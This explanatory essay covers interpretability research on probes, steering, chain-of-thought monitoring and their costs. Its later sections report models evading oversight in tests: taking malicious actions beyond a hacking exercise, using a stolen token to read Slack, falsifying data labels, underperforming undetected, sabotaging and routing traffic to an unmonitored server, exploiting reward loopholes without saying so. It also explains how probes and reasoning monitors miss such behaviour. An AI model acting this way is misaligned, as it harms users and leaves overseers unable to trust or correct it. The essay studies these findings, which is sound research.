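# Interpretability as a Means to Reliable and Controllable AI, and What It Costs

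## What is claimed for interpretability, and how its costs are counted

Interpretability research studies what an AI model computes internally and why it behaves as it does. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but they do not write the rules the model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and finding out what those numbers do is a separate job. Many researchers hope this work will make models more dependable by making them easier to predict, easier to correct and less likely to fail in ways nobody thought to test. It also takes computing and skilled labour, and sometimes makes the model worse. The questions are whether interpretability does make models more dependable, and how large these drawbacks are.

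In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and called this assumption largely untested. The University of Oxford, where both lead authors work, was similarly cautious when it announced the survey, saying that understanding is not a solution on its own but could supply valuable tools.

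### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the text into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list for each token separately. Both components add their result to the list and leave what was there in place. If h is the list, and one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

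h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One of these tokens becomes the next in the output, and the process repeats with the longer text.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Each layer only adds to this list, so the activation at layer 20 is the starting list plus what the twenty layers added. Researchers can separate this sum into its terms and examine what each component contributed.

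Reading an activation along directions works better than reading it number by number, which mostly fails because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space that tends to track one concept or trait. To measure how strongly the concept is present, researchers multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add up the results. In two dimensions, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 1) give a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If scores are high on texts where the model refuses a request and low elsewhere, the direction tracks refusal. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs may then push the model toward refusing, which is the basic technique of steering.

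The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Models are known to store some things in curved or otherwise more complicated shapes.

Behavioural interpretability explains and predicts a model's behaviour from its inputs, outputs and written reasoning alone. It takes few resources and little time, and it works on models whose internals are private. Its weakness is that two models can give the same answers on every test while one uses a reliable rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails on new inputs. Mechanistic interpretability explains behaviour from the model's internal computations, so it has a chance of telling the two apart.

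Most mechanistic tools work on models already trained for other purposes. A smaller body of research trains models to be readable from the start, for instance by forcing most of their internal connections to zero or by making the output pass through a layer of labelled concepts. The concept-layer approach has long had a reputation for reducing accuracy.

### What can be read and what is used

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property of the text or of the model's state. Suppose a probe accurately predicts from the activations at some layer whether the model will refuse a request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to separate two conclusions that people often confuse: that refusal is decodable at that layer, and that the model uses the information there to decide.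 The probe supports only the first, because an earlier layer might encode a different concept that drives both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects.

To test for use, one has to change something and watch the output. One test erases the information. Take the probe's direction w and subtract from the activation h whatever part of it lies along w:

new h = h − (h·w / w·w) w

Here h·w is the score from the toy example, where the subtraction turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero. The model then continues from the altered activation. If its answers change, the information mattered, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Another test, activation patching, adds information instead of removing it. Researchers take the part of the activation that carries the property in one text, insert it while the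 model processes a text without the property, and check whether the output changes.

The gap between the two kinds of information can be large. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google, while the model, instructed to deceive, judged factual statements. They broke the activations into features, which are units of internal representation that researchers can try to interpret. They ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that were at the top of both flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random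 features flipped 1%.

Part of this follows from the design, since the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. The 6% figure is more telling, because it shows that features weighted heavily by the probe had little effect on the behaviour. When the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%, though the order stayed the same. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in a vision model that counts objects. Some late activations no longer affected the answer although a probe could read the count from them, and some middle-layer activations changed the answer although a probe could read almost nothing from them.

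A successful intervention shows only that changing a particular activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that it does not establish that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

### Three things to measure

"Dependable" covers at least three properties, and a tool can improve one while leaving the others alone.

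Reliability is consistent behaviour on new inputs. The international standard on AI terms, which the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes in a standards text, defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running a task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. A system that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A system that always fails also scores 1, though its behaviour is not "intended", so one reads the score alongside accuracy. To test new inputs, the paper rewords the instructions without changing their meaning and divides the new accuracy by the old, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, it found that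 two years of large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The models dated from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better, but the result suggests that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the ranking of systems by such scores can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

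Predictability is the ability to foresee a model's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whether a system's stated confidence matches its record, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The wider sense is the relevant one for interpretability, and it can be tested directly. Two forecasters, human or machine, predict what the model will do on inputs that an explanation of the model was not built on, and only one of them has seen the explanation. If they are right equally often, the explanation may still be true, but it has not made the model more predictable.

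Controllability is the ability to change one behaviour without disturbing others. Testing it requires measuring both the target behaviour and everything else users care about, before and after the change. An edit that cuts flattery from 60% of replies to 10% but also lowers arithmetic accuracy from 90% to 70% would fail this test. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, finds that internal edits often lack robustness and predictability, and likewise calls for side-effect checks alongside the measure of success.

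### The claim, link by link

The case for interpretability is usually that researchers can understand a mechanism, use that understanding to predict what the model will do, intervene to change what they dislike, and then verify that the danger is gone. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

Understanding can fail because the explanation is unstable. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested the readable stand-in networks that researchers train to expose a model's features. In five families of open-weight models, input changes that barely affected the meaning changed which features were dominant, and therefore changed the human-readable explanation.

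Prediction can fail when an explanation fits little beyond the inputs that produced it. Joshi and colleagues cite the example of a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out one piece of a computation. Removing the circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed.

An intervention can fail even when researchers have correctly identified the mechanism. Networks contain backup components, which may take over when researchers disable the original. Barez and colleagues conclude that identifying a mechanism and confirming its causal role do not guarantee reliable control.

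Verification may be the hardest, because it usually means showing that something is absent. If an audit covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. The auditors can report only that they found none in the part they examined.

More encouragingly, a later link can also hold without the earlier ones, so some purposes don't require understanding. Researchers can compute a steering direction by averaging activations over examples of honest replies and over examples of dishonest ones, then subtracting one average from the other, without knowing how the model produces either kind. A probe can give a useful warning even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

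This matters because people defend interpretability in two different forms. The strong form holds that understanding gives assurance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as knowledge of mechanisms that lets one predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach other practical goals, and says this would bring "greater assurances". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment, the match between a model's goals and human ones, concerns what the model optimises for, and that nobody can fully establish it without interpretability. This argument has some force, because behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot fully show that it is absent. However, it argues only that interpretability is necessary, not that the available methods would be enough,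 and the strong form needs all four links to hold at once.

The modest form claims only that internal tools beat the alternatives on some tasks. To be worth using, a tool has to outperform a baseline, a simpler method that is usually prompting (telling the model what to do) or fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples). Orgad and colleagues include this in their checklist for useful research, along with effects that hold across settings and leave other capabilities intact. They report that prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. But the modest form can hold for some tasks and not others, and a single failed link does not refute it. Some researchers have moved toward it under the name "pragmatic interpretability".

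### Four costs

A pharmacy chain that runs a chatbot and wants to use interpretability tools to keep it safe would face four kinds of cost.

Set-up cost is the computing and labour needed before the tool can be used. The pharmacy might pay nurses to label several thousand old conversations as safe or unsafe so that engineers can train a probe. More ambitious tools need far more of both. According to Barez and colleagues, training one kind of readable stand-in network can take thousands of hours on graphics processors, even for a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Set-up cost also includes researchers' time and the other safety work they could have done instead.

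Running cost includes the extra computing and delay each time the model answers, such as the additional second a customer waits while a monitor checks the reply. A linear probe adds almost no computing, because it needs only a multiplication and a sum. Tracing a circuit for every token and having a second model inspect it would add a great deal. Running cost also includes the labour of repeatedly testing these tools, because they can fail without an error message, as when a steering direction stops working on a new kind of question.

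Lost capability is anything the model does worse than before. For example, when the pharmacy steers its chatbot away from agreeing with customers who downplay their symptoms, the chatbot also starts disputing correct statements.

A wrong alarm occurs when a monitor flags a harmless message, such as a parent asking for the maximum dose of a fever medicine for a toddler. Wrong alarms can far outnumber correct ones when dangerous messages are rare. If the chatbot receives a million messages, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 wrong ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, and someone has to review them all or let the software turn away the customers it flags. A higher threshold for raising an alarm would reduce the wrong alarms but let more dangerous messages through.

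## Predicting a model from its outputs and written reasoning

A researcher can study a model from its behaviour alone by changing part of the input and seeing whether the output changes, using a second model to look for odd behaviour, or reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. These methods are the baseline for methods that examine the model's internals. If a probe takes weeks to build, the pharmacy chain has to learn something from it that a few hundred test conversations would not reveal.

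### Changing the input

The simplest experiment keeps a prompt the same except for one part. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so researchers run each version many times and compare the rates:

effect = rate of the behaviour with the change − rate of the behaviour without it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not make clear whether Astra could use the internet, it took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by writing harmful code for an unrelated open-source project. When the institute edited the instructions to rule out the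 internet more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), a drop of about 11.6 percentage points.

That is useful to anyone who deploys the model, and getting it didn't require understanding Astra. But it doesn't explain the 60 runs or the last 2. Astra often wrote in its chain of thought that the environment might be a simulation, and in September the institute was still testing whether this influenced the attacks.

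Edits to a prompt also tend to change more than the experimenter intends. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put Astra in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. Astra falsified labels in none of them, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. The explanation of harm may have caused the drop, but it may also have made the prompt look more like a test of honesty, and counting false labels can't separate the two effects.

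### Searching with a second model

Developers can edit a prompt to test for behaviour that somebody already suspects. To find behaviour that nobody suspects, they can have one model simulate a situation, let the target model act in it, and have another model score the transcript. This mostly takes computing, so they can repeat it thousands of times.

OpenAI tested Astra on real situations, using 54,218 tasks that employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. It removed the final turn from each conversation and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new one. A language model simulated the tools, and a monitor graded every new turn for severity from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, and Sol received 73. One of Astra's flags was for something few people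 would have thought to write a test for. A user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

This is fairly good evidence of how Astra would behave when employees use it. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real transcript out of each pair, the judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would have been picked 50% of the time. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

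The comparison is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having the monitor judge the chain of thought. In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra writes down less incriminating reasoning than Sol. Some of the halving in detected misbehaviour could therefore come from Astra writing less down rather than behaving better. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since changing a deployment safeguard or extracting a password also leaves traces in the model's actions.

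Apollo was more cautious about its own results. Astra's written output showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It also had to compare these rates with those of the older GPT-5.5, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. Behavioural methods don't require access to a model's activations, but outsiders can read its reasoning only if the developer gives them access.

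### Explanations as forecasts

Researchers use counterfactual simulatability to test whether an explanation makes a model more predictable. The model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then change the question, and a person or second model uses the explanation to predict the model's new answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced the test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, published in 2023. If a model writes that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will predict that it also answers yes when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed in this way, and the ones people found more plausible were no better at predicting the model's answers.

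Newer results are better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from 2026, tested 18 models on 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. They measured how much of the forecaster's error the explanation removed:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A forecaster whose accuracy rises from 70% to 76% has removed 6 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 20%. Across the models, the gains ran from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of itself helped more than explanations of it by other models, even stronger ones, so self-explanations seem to contain some information about the model that an observer can't get from its answers. But 5% to 15% of the self-explanations were badly misleading, and even the largest gain left most of the error in place.

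How much explanations help also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit et al., 2025) applied the test to longer texts instead of short answers. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but helped much less with medical suggestions, the task for which the pharmacy chain would want them.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

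The chain of thought appears to explain the answer it accompanies. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To check this, they need to know the cause in advance, for example by planting it themselves.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A or an answer key that the model should not have had. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with open weights,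 in about 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that disclosed it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

The same researchers also trained models in environments with a planted loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This is the more worrying result for anyone hoping to catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning.

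METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, replied in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which argued that the hints were too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the absence of the hint from its reasoning is weak evidence about tasks that take real work. METR repeated the experiment with clues that models could use only after working through several steps. The models then almost always wrote out the steps. Even when they did not say they had relied on a clue, a second model could usually tell from the reasoning whether they had.

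Anthropic's and METR's results can both be right. Anthropic's experiment counts against treating the chain of thought as a full explanation of a model's answer, while METR's supports using it as a record of the model's working. If a model has to write out its reasoning to work through a dangerous plan, the text will contain evidence of that plan. But METR's argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, and which tasks those are changes as models improve.

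### Measuring monitorability, and the tax on it

A model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can infer particular facts about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The monitor doesn't need to know the whole cause of an answer to do this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, presents three kinds of tests for monitorability. OpenAI has since applied these tests to Astra. Some change the environment, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps taken. The rest use tasks where a grader can measure some property of the result, such as cheating on a coding problem, and the monitor has to predict that property.

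The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = share of true cases the monitor catches × share of clean cases it clears

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. A monitor can't raise this score by ignoring a rare problem, as it can with plain accuracy. The score does not measure how many alarms will be correct when the problem is rare in real traffic.

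Monitors that read the chain of thought do substantially better on these tests than monitors that see only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore make monitoring easier without losing capability by replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons long enough to solve as many problems. This usually raises the computing bill, and the researchers call the extra cost the monitorability tax.

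The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's parameters times the tokens it writes. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a set of problems with 1,000 tokens each, and a model with 25 billion needs 6,000 tokens each to do equally well. The larger model uses 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units of computing per problem and the smaller one uses 25 × 6,000 = 150,000, so the tax is 50%. A developer could avoid the extra computing by stopping the smaller model at 4,000 tokens, where the two are equal, but it would then get more answers wrong. At either length, the user waits for more text than the larger model would write.

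Commercial pressure discourages long written reasoning, because customers like quick answers and developers like models that need fewer tokens. Having a second model read the traffic is a separate expense, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a "significant compute cost" for Astra.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had earlier studied whether models can control their chain of thought, and found their reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It warned that this might change if models became able to reshape their reasoning when they knew a monitor was reading it, and much of what it warned about has happened with Astra.

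OpenAI measures how well a model can control its reasoning by giving it a problem and an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lower case. Shorter reasoning is easier to control, so a fair comparison has to hold length constant. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases. Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was about an official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, and still gave the right answer, so a monitor reading its chain of thought would have learned nothing about how it reached that answer.

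That test measures what a model can do when instructed. The system card also reports ordinary monitorability tests, which did not ask for evasion. In those tests, Astra's chain of thought and its full record of reasoning and actions were still less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the impression that the whole finding comes from tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, because it bases the decline in monitorability on those.

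Most of the gap comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter at the same effort setting and more often empty or nearly so, and the gap mostly closes when it reasons at length. To a large extent, Astra's lower token use and its lower monitorability are the same change. The tax suggests making Astra write more as a remedy, but that would not fix everything. Adding a patient's opinion to one set of health questions shifted Astra's answers, but even the longer chains of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. This repeats the planted-hint result in a much stronger model. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheating workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol had more openly called it a way past the constraint.

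The result reversed when the monitor received only actions and outputs, and it did better with Astra than with Sol. In a couple of the tests, this was because Astra was more open, citing the planted influence more often in its final answers. In another, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image data while Astra used conspicuous blocks of encoded text. Astra tried no less to hide the figures, but scored as more monitorable because it was worse at it.

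In other tests, OpenAI asked Astra to evade detection. Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, even by monitors built to catch this. It could sometimes carry out sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's own systems without triggering the alert that pages the security team. In one case it sent a model's traffic to an unmonitored server and presented this as a permitted test alongside its legitimate work. A monitor that had access to both the reasoning and the actions missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had tuned it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. A team that had to answer every page could not run it that way. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text.

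So METR's argument still holds for tasks that need written reasoning, but fewer tasks now do. With written reasoning switched off, a setting OpenAI has no current plans to offer, Astra could do far more than earlier models. The UK institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long the task would take a person, has grown about tenfold.

OpenAI does not yet know why control has increased so much. It saw the increase during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, and is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought there. It is also quite confident that changes to the architecture are not responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts the claim about architecture in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. He points to Astra's use of recurrent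 depth, in which a model passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. A model that can do more between tokens would plausibly need fewer of them, but this is only an argument from plausibility, and OpenAI is better placed to judge because it has the training data.

Penalising a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought is a known danger, because the model may learn to write something more acceptable and go on behaving as before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic applied such training by mistake more than once. Redwood argues that these accidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintended, and that later models may inherit the habit if their training starts from the reasoning of earlier ones. It adds that Anthropic's risk report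 relied little on the chain of thought, so the report's conclusions are less affected, but the reasoning is still less useful as evidence.

### What Anthropic found outside the written reasoning

Using interpretability tools, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in the Claude Mythos series, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this in its reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed this suspicion. OpenAI's figure of 9.6% for Astra counts only awareness that appeared in the reasoning, so the true rate could be higher.

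The chain of thought was still useful elsewhere. When researchers had Mythos Preview continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against a research project, it continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 12% for an earlier version and 3% and 4% for two older Claude models. It was also much more likely than those two models to produce outputs that didn't match its reasoning, which *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes as a sign of covert behaviour. Noticing such a mismatch requires reading both the reasoning and the output.

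For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic combined the behavioural search with internal evidence. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored whether an internal sense of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. This was the case in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this leaves out what a user of the audit most needs to know, which is whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and by how much.

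## Probes that read a model's internal state

Monitoring a model's chain of thought can reveal only what the model writes down, and it usually requires a second language model to read the text. A probe uses activations the model already computes, and is small enough to run on every message. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published studies in January 2026 of probes built for their commercial models, so the compute requirements of probes are better documented than those of most interpretability tools.

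### From labelled texts to an alarm

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants an alarm for conversations in which a customer may have taken an overdose. Its engineers collect conversations and label each one 1 if it fits that description and 0 if it doesn't. They run the texts through the chatbot's model and save the activations from one layer, usually near the middle. Then, without changing the model, they train a vector w with one weight for every number in an activation.

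As with any direction, multiplying w with an activation gives a score for one token. A conversation has many tokens, so the engineers also need a pooling rule, which turns the token scores into one score for the whole text. The simplest rule is to average them. If x₁ to xₙ are the activations for a text of n tokens, and b is a constant that training also sets, a mean-pooled linear probe computes

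score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 2 becomes 88%. Training adjusts w and b until texts labelled 1 get high probabilities and texts labelled 0 get low ones, and penalises confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 88% receives a penalty of 0.13 if the conversation was about an overdose and 2.13 if it wasn't.

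The last step is to set a threshold, which engineers should choose using conversations the probe wasn't trained on. When a score exceeds the threshold, the system can raise an alarm, stop the reply or pass the conversation to a more careful check. Developers can also use the score as a signal in training.

### Losing a short passage in a long text

Averaging works badly when the evidence is in one small part of a text. Take a message of 100 tokens, half of which score 6 while the other half score −1. Leaving out b, the average is 2.5, well above a threshold of 0. Now paste the message into a document of 10,000 tokens in which everything else scores −1. The average becomes

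(50 × 6 − 9,950 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.965

and there is no alarm, although the harmful passage hasn't changed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found an extreme case of this at Google DeepMind. They trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly program code. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in the long prompts. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average with learned weights, still missed 88%.

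Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem. In the example above, the maximum is 6 for both the short message and the long document. The team's version, MultiMax, first passes each activation through a small network, which gives a new list of numbers y for each token. It then uses several trained vectors, v₁ to v_H, and adds up the highest score that each of them reaches anywhere in the text:

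score = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + … + max(v_H·y)

But a single token can now set off the alarm, and a long text has many chances to contain one that does. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless message of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Something like this happened in the tests, where one MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts. A version with twenty vectors missed none of the attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

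The team's preferred design, a compromise, computes a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. This reduces the effect of a single stray token and gives a harmful passage the same weight in a long document as in a short one. The probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that the mean and two kinds of weighted average beat the maximum at detecting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a request for help with an attack can fit in one sentence. Choosing a pooling rule therefore involves guessing where in a text the evidence will be.

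### What a probe adds to the computing bill

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that makes 140 billion operations per token. If its activations have 8,192 numbers, a linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions:

2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token

Running one probe adds about one part in 8.5 million to the model's computation, so the pharmacy could run a thousand different probes on every token and add only about 0.01%.

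A second model with 70 billion parameters that reads the same conversation adds 140 billion operations per token, which doubles the computation. A monitor with 8 billion parameters adds 16 billion, or about 11%. These estimates follow McKenzie and colleagues, who leave out the computation that grows with the square of the text's length because it was small for their texts.

A probe saves compute only if the model has already produced the activations it reads. Running the 70-billion-parameter model just to get those activations would take as much compute as running a second model.

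Counting operations also leaves out the work of getting the activations to the probe. Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that the software companies use to serve language models processes many users' requests in one batch, changes the batch at every step and doesn't pass on the activations. Engineers therefore have to extract them and work out which numbers belong to which user. Khatri's tool for this has about 10,800 lines of code. In a test on a laptop with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, any effect on speed was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Eight small-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model needed to produce one. Each step is much shorter on the graphics processors that companies use, so the same probes would take a larger share of it, and Khatri makes no claim about the overhead there. Waiting for a probe's result can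 also delay every other user in the batch.

### Probes against language models as monitors

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language models at identifying high-stakes conversations. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples, then removed those that a simple word-counting program could classify easily, so that the probes wouldn't just rely on words such as "trivial". They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The six test datasets came from other sources and included medical transcripts, mental-health discussions and conversations in which a model uses software tools.

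They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best probes averaged above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the computation. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to do the classification itself, did better than the probes.

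The gap is more visible at a strict threshold. When the monitors could flag only 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language model caught 55%. If the pharmacy had 100 dangerous messages in a million, a probe with these rates would find 43 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

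Adding 32 training examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, which beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the researchers didn't give the language models the same extra examples. The result is still useful to the pharmacy, which could label 256 conversations in a few days. Once the activations were available, training a probe took at most two hours on one graphics processor, and computing for the whole project cost about $7,000.

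The researchers also tried a cascade, in which a probe scores every text and passes only some of them to a detector that needs more compute. They passed on the texts whose probe scores were nearest the middle of the ranking, where the probe was least certain, and averaged the two detectors' scores for those texts. Sending 40% of the texts to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters worked as well as running that model alone on all of them.

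### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard for any detector because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Their training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that became attacks over several turns. The team deliberately made the test data different. The ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. Other test sets contained the very long prompts, harmless questions about security, longer conversations and attacks rewritten to avoid detection.

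To compare detectors with a single number, the team took a weighted average of the error rates on the various test sets. A missed attack has weight 5, a wrong alarm on a harmless security question has weight 2, and a wrong alarm on ordinary traffic has weight 50:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

Suppose there is one test set of each kind, and a detector misses 10% of attacks, flags 10% of security questions and flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts. Its weighted error is (5 × 10 + 2 × 10 + 50 × 0.5) / 57, or about 1.7%. Flagging 0.5% of ordinary prompts adds half as much to this error as missing 10% of attacks. Such weights make sense when nearly all traffic is harmless, but they mean that a detector with a very low weighted error can miss many attacks.

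The team compared its probes with Gemini models that it had prompted to classify the same texts.

| | Linear probe, mean | MultiMax probe | Ten-token-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
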